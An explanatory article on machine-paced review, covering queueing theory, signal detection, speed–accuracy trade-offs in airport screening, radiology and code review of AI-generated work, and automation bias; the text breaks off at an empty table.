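# Machine-paced review: how automation changes the speed and quality of human judgment

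## What it means for a machine to set the pace

In machine-paced work, equipment, software or a queue determines when each item arrives and how long the worker may spend on it. In self-paced work, the worker decides both. A reviewer who searches X-ray images of luggage for prohibited items might work both ways in one day. In the morning, she presses a key when she is ready for the next image and looks at it for as long as she likes. In the afternoon, a computer replaces the image every ten seconds, whether or not she has made up her mind. The bags and the rules are the same, but she can no longer spend less time on easy bags and more on hard ones. In the morning, she might clear a half-empty rucksack in three seconds and spend a minute on a case full of cables. In the afternoon, she has ten seconds for each and can't use the seven left over from the rucksack to examine the case.

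Throughput is the number of items a machine, person or team completes per unit of time. A machine that shows a reviewer one image every ten seconds has a throughput of 360 images an hour, and a technician could double it by changing a timer. Review capacity is the number of items a reviewer can check per unit of time at a stated level of accuracy, and changing the timer doesn't affect it. Suppose the reviewer finds nine in ten prohibited items when she works at 200 images an hour, and fewer when she works faster. Her capacity at the nine-in-ten standard is then 200 images an hour, so she can't meet that standard when the machine shows her 360.

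The term "machine-paced" comes from factory work. Hurrell and Colligan (1987), in *Machine Pacing and Shiftwork*, cited an estimate of more than 50 million people worldwide in machine-paced jobs, and most of the research they reviewed concerned assembly lines. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Work Pacing* (2011) lists the advantages for employers as faster service, less stock waiting on the factory floor, shorter training and lower hourly wages. The same entry advises employers to leave tasks with a high mental or perceptual load self-paced, which would cover most reviewing. Hurrell and Colligan had already noticed that computers were creating a new kind of paced job, which involved searching, recognising and deciding rather than physical effort. AI coding tools have added another. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe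 tools that produce code faster than people can review it. The pace depends on how much code the tools produce, and nobody designed it for the reviewers.

### Control over the start and over the duration

Hurrell and Colligan sort jobs by who starts the task and who controls how long it lasts. If the worker controls both, the job is self-paced, and if the machine controls both, it is fully machine-paced. Researchers had hardly studied mixed cases by 1987. In one such case, a reviewer may open a file when she likes, but it closes after a minute. In another, a program may put a case on her screen unasked and then wait as long as she needs.

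They also separate three measures of time. Service time is how long the worker spends on an item. Cycle time runs from the start of one item to the start of the next, so it includes any waiting. Tolerance time is how long an item stays available before the worker misses it. In the afternoon arrangement, cycle time and tolerance time are both ten seconds, so a reviewer who decides on a bag in six seconds waits four for the next one, and she runs out of time on a bag that needs twelve.

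A machine can therefore run more slowly than a worker's average speed and still make her miss items, because the tolerance time has to cover her longest inspections as well as her typical ones. In *Operating Characteristics of Passenger Screening Processes*, Leone and Das (2010) analysed 12,383 X-ray inspections at ten checkpoints in large US airports. The mean inspection time was about 7 seconds, and the longest inspection took 120. Across all the airports they studied, officers made about 80% of their decisions within ten seconds. A ten-second limit would be longer than the mean but would still cut short about one inspection in five.

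The speed of work is also distinct from who controls it. *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload* describes an experiment in which people did a tile task alongside a robot. They reported less workload when the robot was slower, but their own autonomy had the more prominent effect. Older studies often don't separate speed from control. Hurrell and Colligan complain that many authors didn't record who controlled what or how tight the timing was, so readers learn little more than that the work was "paced".

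### A window, a queue or a quota

A fixed window is the plainest way for a machine to set the pace, and airports use one for checked luggage. The procedure appears in TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (2015), a design manual from the US Transportation Security Administration. A scanner examines every bag that fits inside it and clears most of them without human help. When it raises an alarm, the bag keeps travelling along the conveyor while its image goes to an officer in a separate room. She typically has 45 seconds at most to clear it. If she has not decided by then, the conveyor takes the bag to colleagues who open it and test for traces of explosives. (HSToday has since carried notice of a version 8.0 of the manual, so the 45 seconds belong to the 2015 edition.)

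The officer can finish early but not late. Planners assumed she would need 20 seconds on average, which leaves her some slack, and any bag she hasn't decided on in time gets a closer inspection. This default matters because if the conveyor sent undecided bags to the aircraft instead, every slow decision could let a threat through.

Researchers sometimes impose a much tighter time limit. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* showed each bag for no more than 4 seconds, because inspections at busy checkpoints average 3 to 5 seconds. This limit turns an average into a maximum, whereas an officer at a real checkpoint who averages 4 seconds can still spend 20 seconds on a confusing bag.

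She can do so because hand luggage is screened differently from checked luggage, although the two scanners do much the same job. Leone and Das call US checkpoint screening "unpaced" because no rule limits the time per item. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out that the officer can stop or reverse the belt, and that the image stays in place until she moves the belt forward. The work is therefore self-paced by the test of who starts and ends the task.

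Passengers are waiting behind the belt, though, and the TSA aimed to keep their wait to ten minutes. Leone and Das cite an observational study in which officers inspected laptops faster as the queue grew. A queue is the second way to set a pace. It doesn't limit the time spent on any single item, but every extra minute spent on one adds a minute to the wait of everything behind it. The reviewer still formally controls her time, but the longer the queue, the more total waiting each extra minute causes.

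A radiologist's reading list is an example of machine pacing, although radiologists choose which scans to read. *LBA*, a paper on assigning patients to medical staff, describes scans going into shared storage, where radiologists pick the ones they want. Each scan has a soft deadline, and the risk to the patient grows as the reading runs late. The paper considers it impractical to show every radiologist every scan, because that overloads them with information, or to give each radiologist one scan at a time, because that leaves them no autonomy.

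Software now makes more of these choices. At the health system in *Advanced machine learning in action*, radiologists read from the top of the list down, and when an algorithm detects a suspected brain bleed on a routine scan, it immediately moves that scan up. The system in *Integrated Automatic Examination Assignment Reduces Radiologist Interruptions* assigns unreported examinations to radiologists, starting with the patients who have the soonest appointments, and emails each radiologist the cases to prioritize. Hospitals have good reason to want this. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detect a brain bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. Another review, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, reports that algorithms that reorder the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while tools that only display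 a notification cut it by 7.6%. These systems set the order of the scans but don't limit how long a radiologist can look at each one. She decides when she has finished, though she still has a deadline to meet.

AI-written code also arrives in a queue. A programmer, or an AI tool working for one, submits a pull request, a proposed change to a body of software. A reviewer comments on the changed lines, the author revises them, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the result. The work is nominally self-paced, since the reviewer has no time limit and chooses when to open each request, but the volume of requests puts pressure on her. In the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests to review, including low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers.

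Older definitions of machine pacing would miss a programmer with forty pull requests waiting. The questionnaire in *Risk factors for shoulder disorders among French workers* asked whether the automatic rate of a machine or the automatic movement of a product imposed people's pace, and she could truthfully answer no to both. Findings about "machine-paced workers" therefore come mostly from people with far less control over their time than she has, so applying them to her requires some care.

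The last way a machine can set the pace is through a quota. A target of 60 reviews in a six-hour day allows six minutes each, and a target of 90 allows four. The reviewer may still spend twenty minutes on a change that worries her if she spends less on others. She can choose which changes to review most carefully, but the quota limits how careful she can be overall. *Algorithmic management*, a study of software that directs workers, describes programs that set targets from past performance data, which keeps raising the standard, and warehouse scanners that show workers the day's target. For reviewers, the machine's output can determine the quota. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI, which lengthened the review queue and roughly doubled the load per reviewer.

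### Errors, decline, fatigue and stress

People who say that a fast pace "wears reviewers out" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A reviewer can make an error on a single item because she had too little time for it, even if she is fully rested and has just started work. Experimenters measure this effect by giving reviewers comparable items with more time and with less. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that participants under high time pressure were less accurate and searched less of the image before declaring a bag harmless.

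The vigilance decrement is a decline in how often or how quickly people detect rare targets as they spend longer on a monitoring task. Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, made it a subject of research. To study it, experimenters hold the pace constant and compare performance in, for example, the fifth minute and the thirtieth. Because this decline comes from time on task rather than pace, it calls for different remedies. A rest break may restore attention late in a watch, but it does not lengthen a four-second window for judging an item.

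Mental fatigue is tiredness and reluctance to continue effort after prolonged mental work, and researchers usually assess it by asking people how they feel. How tired reviewers feel may not match how many faults they miss. The developers Newman and colleagues interviewed connected heavier review loads with fatigue and shallow review. Their accounts are good evidence of how the work feels and what they believe they are doing, but not of how many defects they missed.

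Stress is the strain of facing demands that a person cannot easily meet or control. Researchers measure it with anxiety questionnaires, heart rate and the hormones workers excrete. Hurrell and Colligan review the bodily, psychological and performance effects of pacing separately. This separation makes sense because a worker may keep up her output even when the pace strains her physically or psychologically.

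### Two ways to miss more

The first two outcomes, which concern performance, need one more distinction. A screener scores a *hit* when she reports a prohibited item that is there, and a *false alarm* when she reports one in a harmless bag. Signal detection theory separates two reasons her hits might fall. She may have become worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, or she may only have become more reluctant to raise an alarm.

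The theory treats each bag as giving the screener a certain amount of evidence that something is wrong. Harmless bags vary, because a hairdryer can look a little like a gun, and so do dangerous ones, because a gun seen end-on can look like very little. The evidence from each kind of bag forms a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence she requires before she reports a target: a cut-off somewhere along the same scale. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the share of true cases found. "Detection rate" is a safer name for that.)

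If the two curves have the same spread, the calculation is short:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, z is 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12. Suppose the screener sees 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a prohibited item, and her hit rate later falls to 70%. The table shows two ways this could happen, with the cut-off measured in standard deviations above the average harmless bag.

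| | Hits | False alarms | Prohibited items missed | Harmless bags flagged | Cut-off | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 1.28 | 2.12 |
| More cautious | 70% | about 5.5% | 30 | about 50 | 1.60 | 2.12 |
| Worse discrimination | 70% | 10% | 30 | 90 | 1.28 | 1.81 |

Either way, ten more prohibited items get past her. The cautious screener can tell the bags apart as well as ever, but she now requires more evidence before she flags one. If a supervisor persuaded her to flag bags more readily, her hit rate and false alarm rate would both return to their old levels. In the other case, where her d′ has fallen to 1.81, she could return to 80% hits only by flagging about 17% of harmless bags, or some 150 of them instead of 90. Both changes occur in practice. Speed and colleagues note that d′ generally falls during long watches, while reluctance to report a target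 rises.

All of this depends on knowing which bags were dangerous, and testers know because they put the items there. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, for example, 124 professional screeners judged 128 images, half of which the researchers had merged with a prohibited item. In a live queue of pull requests, nobody knows beforehand which ones are faulty, so a drop in a reviewer's rejection rate could mean that the code has improved, that she wants stronger evidence before she objects, or that she has stopped seeing the faults.

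## When items arrive faster than people can review them

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, uses two rates to predict how much work piles up between a machine and the person who checks its output. The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the number of items that arrive per hour. The review rate, μ (mu), is the number a reviewer completes per hour when she always has one waiting. If her average review takes five minutes, μ is 12. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the review rate, λ/μ. At ten arrivals an hour, her utilisation is 10/12, or 83%, and she has nothing to review the other 17% of the time.

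The reviewer could take on nearly two more items an hour without the backlog growing forever, but items would wait much longer.

### How waiting time depends on utilisation

Little's law connects the length of a queue to the time items spend in it:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, including the one under review, λ is the average arrival rate, and W is the average time an item spends in the system. The law holds for almost any queue that isn't growing without limit, whatever the pattern of arrivals. If a team has 40 open pull requests on average and receives eight a day, the average request stays open for five days.

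The simplest model for calculating W from the two rates assumes one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare. With a mean of five minutes, 63% of reviews take less than the mean, and 5% take more than fifteen minutes. Airport inspection times look roughly exponential. Leone and Das found a mean of 7 seconds, with 80% of decisions made within ten seconds, and an exponential distribution with the same mean would put 76% within ten seconds.

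The model leads to a short formula. A new item finds, on average, L items ahead of it. Each of them needs another 1/μ hours on average, including the one under review, because with exponential times the expected time remaining is the same however long a review has already lasted. The new item then needs its own review. So W = (L + 1)/μ, and replacing L with λW gives:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The average time in the system therefore depends on the gap between the two rates, and it rises steeply as the gap closes. For a reviewer who completes 12 items an hour:

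| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |
| 13 | 108% | no limit | grows by about 1 an hour |

Increasing arrivals from 10 to 11.5 an hour adds 15% to the reviewer's work but quadruples the average time between an item's arrival and the end of its review. At 13 an hour, the formula no longer applies because items arrive faster than she can review them. She falls behind by an average of one item an hour, leaving a backlog of eight after an eight-hour day and forty after a five-day week.

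Queues form even when a reviewer has spare capacity on average, because she can't save idle time for later. If no items arrive for ten minutes, she loses the time for two reviews and can't recover it when four items later arrive together. At 50% utilisation, she soon has another quiet spell to catch up, but at 96% quiet spells are rare, so each cluster of items tends to arrive before she has cleared the previous one.

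### Uneven review times

The items' difficulty matters too, even if the average review time stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI drafts, use a standard formula that covers any distribution of review times, again with random arrivals and a single reviewer or team:

average wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

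Here ρ is utilisation, and c² measures how much review times vary, calculated as their variance divided by the square of their mean. If every review takes the same time, c² is 0. If review times are exponentially distributed, c² is 1, and adding the average review time to the wait gives 1/(μ − λ) again.

If the reviewer who receives 11 items an hour takes exactly five minutes on each, items wait 27.5 minutes on average before she starts on them. If her review times are exponentially distributed with the same five-minute mean, the average wait is 55 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32, the mean is still five minutes, but the average wait is about 117 minutes. The long reviews fill 64% of her working time, so an item that arrives while she is busy usually arrives during one, and several more will probably arrive before she finishes it.

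Bartolucci and Vivo apply this to teams that adopt AI. In their main example, a person needs about an hour to do a task from scratch. With AI, she spends half an hour checking a draft, but she misses an error in 15% of drafts, and each of these later takes the team well over two hours to repair. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51, while c² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. When tasks arrive at a rate of 0.5 an hour, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, waits are shorter with AI, because the team is so close to its capacity that the time saved matters more than the added variation. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the average wait is about five hours without AI and three with it. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. To learn whether AI shortens its own waits, a real team would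 have to record how much human time each draft takes, including repairs.

### Fixed windows and buffers

So far the reviewer has taken as long as she needs while other items waited. Suppose instead that a machine shows her one item every six minutes and removes it when the next arrives. She still averages five minutes a review when nobody interrupts her, so ten items an hour is within her capacity of 12. But if her review times are exponentially distributed, e^(−6/5), or about 30%, of the items need more than six minutes, and the machine removes them before she has finished.

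She works for only about 58% of the hour, so she isn't short of time overall. The window would have to be 15 minutes long to cut off no more than one item in twenty, limiting her to four items an hour, a third of her capacity. The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the time pressure on the officer who checks luggage images at an airport. If the officer's decisions took an average of 20 seconds, as planners assumed, and the times were exponentially distributed, about one bag in ten would reach the 45-second limit undecided.

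A buffer, a place where items can wait, lets the reviewer use the minutes left over from easy items on hard ones. If items still arrive every six minutes but can wait as long as necessary, she finishes all of them instead of losing 30%, and the average item waits about 11 minutes before she starts it.

Most buffers have a limit, whether it is the length of a conveyor or the number of cases a clinic will hold. The next table returns to random arrivals, at ten an hour, and shows how many items find the buffer full and leave without a review:

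| Waiting places | Share of items lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 9 | 3% |

The first few places in the buffer help most because they absorb chance clusters of arrivals. At ten arrivals an hour, the reviewer always catches up eventually. At 13 an hour, she can complete only 12 of every 13 items, and the other is lost or waits indefinitely. Any buffer eventually fills at that rate, and a larger one only delays people noticing the problem.

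### How people's speed changes under load

These formulas hold μ constant, which means the reviewer works at the same speed whether one item is waiting or fifty. Kc and Terwiesch (2009) tested that assumption at a large US teaching hospital in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*. They began with the porters who move patients between departments, because a porter can't shorten a job by skipping part of it. They analysed about 17,000 trips, measuring load as the share of porters who were busy in the hour the trip began. They controlled for the route, equipment, time of day and individual porter.

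When load was 20% higher, trips took about 3% less time, which saved under half a minute on the average 13-minute trip. But after four hours of load ten percentage points above the shift's normal level, trips took about 0.9% longer. Managers tracked each porter's times electronically, so the porters had a reason to hurry when requests piled up.

Changes this small matter a good deal when a reviewer is near her limit, though they would hardly matter if she had plenty of spare time. If she normally completes 12 items an hour and receives 11, working 3% faster would cut the average time an item spends waiting and being reviewed from 60 minutes to about 44. Working 0.9% slower would raise it to about 67. But moving patients is physical work, so reviewers may not change speed by the same amounts.

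Kc and Terwiesch also followed 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, who stayed an average of 13 days. Here they measured load as the share of beds in use. When load rose 10%, stays were more than two days shorter. They also calculated how much earlier the unit discharged patients than their medical condition predicted. By that measure the same rise accounted for only 0.7 days, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Sustained pressure again had the opposite effect. When load ran one percentage point above normal for a week, stays were about 2% longer.

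By the paper's formula, a rise of 0.1 in its measure of overwork was also associated with about 2.2 percentage points more deaths in hospital, against an average of 6.8%. A rise of 0.1 is large, since the measure's standard deviation was only 0.07. The current load had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital. The data are observational, and patients who arrive after a hard week may differ in ways the records don't show. The length of a hospital stay is also a poor stand-in for the time spent on a judgment, because a ward can send people home sooner without anyone working faster.

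*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later study, found a different pattern in two years of records from 203 California hospitals. Patients stayed longer as occupancy rose, until a tipping point after which hospitals discharged patients early to relieve the crowding. One likely reason for the longer stays is that patients share scanners, operating theatres and specialists, so a busy hospital can slow down even when each member of staff works harder. Code reviewers could face similar delays when they need a shared test system or an answer from the code's author.

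Pressure may also lead people to leave things out. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied the trauma department of a large urban hospital and found that overworked physicians generated less revenue per patient. The study looked at how often patients received the "high-severity" status that affects what the hospital is paid. A measure of patients treated per hour would miss this effect.

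### When recent work slows the next task

Engineers who design control rooms have built such changes of speed into the queue itself. In the model of Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, a number x between 0 and 1 represents the operator's recent workload. It climbs towards 1 while she works and falls towards 0 while she rests:

dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

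Here b is 1 while she is working and 0 while she is idle, and τ sets how slowly the effect of past work fades. The time she needs for a task depends on the value of x when she starts. In the assumed U-shaped curve, she is slow when she has had little to do, fastest at a moderate workload and slow again after a long unbroken stretch.

Two years later, Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, used the curve 229x² − 267x + 99 for the seconds an operator takes per task, where x runs from 0 for a completely idle operator to 1 for one who never stops. The time falls from 99 seconds at x = 0 to a minimum of 21 seconds at about x = 0.58, then rises to 61 seconds at x = 1, which is 59 tasks an hour.

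A gate can hold back the next task until x has fallen to a chosen threshold. It works least well for an operator whose past work affects her for a very long time. Even then, with the threshold at about 0.66, she spends 22 seconds on each task and rests for 12, so she completes about 105 tasks an hour. Savla and Frazzoli proved that when identical tasks arrive at a steady rate, no other way of timing them can sustain a higher rate than a gate with the right threshold.

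In the model, a temporary surge can also cause a lasting backlog. If a task arrives every 45 seconds and there is no gate, the same operator can settle into working about half the time and taking 23 seconds per task. But if a burst of tasks pushes x above about 0.86, she becomes too slow to get a rest before the next task arrives. Her time per task gradually rises to 61 seconds, and the backlog grows even after arrivals return to normal, whereas with a gate she would recover.

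In this model, mixing task sizes raises the maximum rate of work the operator can sustain, even though uneven review times lengthen the wait in an ordinary queue. Because x can't exceed 1, a very long task adds little more to her workload than a moderately long one, so she needs proportionally less rest after it. Savla and Frazzoli left the analysis of average waiting times to future research, so a mixture might still make the typical item wait longer.

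All of these figures depend on the curve, and Savla and Frazzoli describe the experimental support for it as "loose". Siew (2011) explains in *Task Allocation Policies for State Dependent Queues* that this support came from decision times in a task where people classified targets. The 2009 and 2011 models also leave out mistakes. Siew added them by counting only the tasks an operator completes correctly. She then ran a small trial in which people answered multiple-choice questions about verbal analogies. She reports that controlling the workload improved their performance, but calls the trial a proof of concept. It is reasonable evidence that timing can matter, but it doesn't show that enforced rests would nearly double the number of reviews a software team completes.

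### What an overloaded system can do

If 13 items an hour keep arriving for a reviewer who completes 12, she or her organisation has to change something. They have five options and often use several together.

Letting items wait longer works only if the overload is temporary, because otherwise the wait keeps growing. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 items an hour and 13 arrive. After eight hours she is about eight items behind. If arrivals then drop to ten an hour, she catches up in about four hours.

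Adding a second reviewer of the same speed would cut the average wait to about two minutes, though each reviewer would be busy only 54% of the time. Keeping pace with further growth is harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) treats the load on an institution as the number of submissions multiplied by the review time for each. If that load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The paper's model is theoretical and uncalibrated, but sudden jumps do occur. Naito cites Japan Patent Office figures showing 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

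**Reviewers can spend less time on each item.** If the reviewer cuts her average from five minutes to four, she can complete 15 items an hour, and the average time in the system settles at 30 minutes, but she may make more mistakes. AI help can also save time, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that any estimate of the saving has to account for the time spent on checking and later repairs. In their example, AI reduces the human time per task from 60 minutes to 51. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the team must send at least 61% of them through the AI to stop the backlog growing. At 1.2 an hour, the backlog grows even if the team sends all of them through the AI.

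People can also judge badly when to hurry. In *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2023), participants looked for mines in videos while a display showed how many tasks were waiting. They performed substantially better when software recommended the best policy.

**Review fewer items.** If three of the 13 items pass without review, the other ten take an average of 30 minutes to get through. Bartolucci and Vivo work out which drafts a reviewer should let through if she wants to minimise the combined cost of delays and missed errors. She should check a draft only if she thinks its chance of containing an error is above a threshold:

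threshold = θ/(κK)

K is the loss from a missed error, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk of one, and θ is the loss from the delay that extra checking causes for the rest of the queue. As the queue becomes more congested, θ rises, and so does the threshold, the chance of error above which a draft gets reviewed. In one example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error would be reviewed before the change but not after it. A draft with a 50% chance would still be reviewed, but for about 13 minutes instead of 46. In this model, the reviewer checks less because each minute she spends on one draft delays the others, not because she is tired or careless. She does so just when more of the drafts are faulty.

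Reducing arrivals from 13 an hour to ten has the same effect on the queue as letting three items an hour through unchecked, but the reviewer still sees everything that arrives. Slowing the growth in arrivals also delays overload longer than a single increase in staff. In Naito's model, with a fixed number of reviewers, cutting the growth of the load from 30% a year to 15% nearly doubles the time before it exceeds their capacity. A company can limit how much its own coding tools submit, but a patent office has to set rules for applicants it doesn't employ.

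## Accuracy when each judgment gets less time

A reviewer who hurries to keep up with a queue will probably make more mistakes. Psychologists use the term "speed–accuracy trade-off" for the rise in errors when the same person makes the same kind of judgment faster. The definition compares a person with herself because people differ in skill. A radiologist who reads scans twice as fast as a colleague may have more experience, so her low error rate wouldn't mean the colleague could safely speed up.

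### How evidence builds up before a decision

Psychologists often explain the trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, which *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) presents as a model of choices between two answers. Suppose a screener is deciding whether a bag is dangerous or harmless. As she looks, she picks up evidence for either answer and keeps a running total, starting at zero. On average, the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, but noise of strength s pushes it back and forth. She gives the correct answer if the total reaches +a before −a, and the wrong one if noise carries it to −a first.

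The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence she requires before she commits herself to either answer. It differs from the criterion in signal detection theory, which determines how ready she is to call a bag dangerous rather than harmless. When she hurries, she lowers a and gives both answers sooner. Two formulas describe the result:

error probability = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

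The first formula comes from converting the running total into odds. If both answers were equally likely at the start, a total of x in favour of one answer gives odds of exp(2vx/s²) to 1 that it is right. The screener always answers when the total in favour of one answer reaches a, so the odds that she is right are exp(2va/s²) to 1.

The second formula follows from the first. The total ends at +a when she is right and at −a when she is wrong, so its average final value is a × (1 − 2 × error probability), or a × tanh(va/s²). (The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows.) The total moves at an average rate of v, so dividing its average final value by v gives the average time.

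With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Boundary (a) | Mean decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 18% |
| 0.375 | 0.13 | 32% |

Halving the boundary from 1.5 to 0.75 cuts the average decision from 1.36 units of time to 0.48 and raises errors from about 5% to 18%. The screener makes nearly three times as many decisions an hour, and each is nearly four times as likely to be wrong, so she makes about eleven times as many errors an hour. Halving the boundary from 3 to 1.5 saves more time per decision and adds fewer than five errors per hundred decisions. A very careful reviewer can therefore speed up with little loss of accuracy, while one who is already hurrying loses a lot of accuracy to save a little time.

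These formulas apply when the screener decides for herself when she has seen enough. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) calls this arrangement "free response" and distinguishes it from "interrogation", in which someone else chooses when she has to answer. If a machine gives her a fixed time T for each bag, and she gives the answer her total favours when time runs out, her error probability is Φ(−v√T/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

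With a fixed window of 1.36 units, she gets 12% of bags wrong, compared with 5% when she spent 1.36 units on average but chose when to stop. With a window of 0.48 units, she gets 25% wrong instead of 18%. She can't use the time left over from quick decisions on slow ones, so in this model machine pacing reduces accuracy even when the average time per item stays the same.

A reviewer spends part of each window seeing the image and pressing a key, which researchers call non-decision time. If that takes 1 second, shortening the window from 4 seconds to 2.5 seconds halves the time left for weighing the evidence.

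The model fits a long review poorly. It assumes a single choice between two answers and a steady flow of evidence, whereas a code reviewer may read several files, form a suspicion, run a test and wait for the author to reply. She also decides where to look, and if she never opens the file that contains the fault, she gathers no evidence about it, however high her boundary. Hurried reviewers may skip files or tests, just as participants in the luggage experiment searched less of each image under time pressure. The formulas can't predict how many faults a reviewer would miss that way, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy falls when people hurry through complex work.

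### Experts who read faster

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) tested five radiologists at two reading speeds. They first measured how long each normally took to report on a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported on 12 scans at that speed and on another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. At normal speed, the five made 6 major misses in 60 reports, or 10%. At double speed, they made 16 in 60, or about 27%, and four of the five did worse. Because they also read twice as many scans per hour, they made more than five times as many major misses per hour.

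The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). But the test treated the 60 reports at each speed as independent, although they all came from the same five people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called the work a pilot study and recommended a larger one at several hospitals, with cases closer to a radiologist's average workload. The experiment also tested a severe cut in time, so it doesn't show how many more faults a reviewer would miss if she went from five minutes an item to four.

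Speed may change what experts report as well as how well they see. Edwards and colleagues gave fourteen radiologists 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. The radiologists made fewer false alarms under time pressure, but they may only have become more reluctant to report anything, in which case they would also have missed more disease. Nearly all of them halved their reporting time, though they said they couldn't have kept up that pace.

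Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of radiology reports with and without discrepancies. For CT scans, radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on reports with discrepancies and 25.0 on those without. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 27 CT exams and times that varied by more than 15 minutes, the CT comparison could have missed a real difference of several minutes.

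Even a large study of this kind could miss the effect of haste, because difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors. In the drift-diffusion model, if an item provides evidence at half the usual rate and the boundary stays at 1.5, the average decision takes 1.9 units of time instead of 1.36, and errors rise from 5% to 18%. In the records alone, slow decisions would look less accurate, even though the same reviewer would make more errors on the difficult items if she hurried.

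According to AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*, radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts in which they made an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists are less accurate when they are busy, because a shift of sixty exams has twice as many chances for an error as a shift of thirty. Even if every exam carried the same small risk, shifts with errors would be busier on average, and this could explain the whole gap if the number of exams per shift had a standard deviation of about 21. Busy shifts may also be longer, and detection can decline with time on task for reasons unrelated to speed.

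In the same data, shifts with perceptual errors, in which the radiologist overlooked something visible, averaged 49.5 exams, while shifts with errors of interpretation averaged 43.3. The difference is consistent with busy radiologists searching less thoroughly, but the figures can't establish the cause.

Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a review by Muroff and Berlin, who found that many studies on the subject used few radiologists and few exams. The experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues also has this weakness, but it had the same radiologists read comparable cases at different speeds. Its evidence that a large increase in speed causes misses is therefore stronger than the hospital records' evidence that it doesn't.

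### Automation bias

Much of the work in a machine-paced queue now arrives with a machine's suggestion attached, such as a suspicious area marked on a scan or a recommendation to approve a change to a program. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it properly.

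The outcome of a review may not show whether the reviewer checked anything, since someone who approves a pull request without a written comment may have read every line or none. Experimenters therefore include suggestions they know are wrong and count how often people accept them. A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

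Haste could increase automation bias because accepting a suggestion takes almost no time, while checking it may take as long as doing the task unaided. Psychologists also point to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes people starting from the suggested answer and adjusting until they reach one that seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so someone with little time may stop while still close to the machine's answer.

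The drift-diffusion model can represent this as a head start. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) includes an error formula for a total that doesn't start at zero. Suppose that the machine's suggestion moves the screener's starting total by 0.5 towards the answer it recommends. With v and s again equal to 1, her error rates are:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
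|---|---|---|---|
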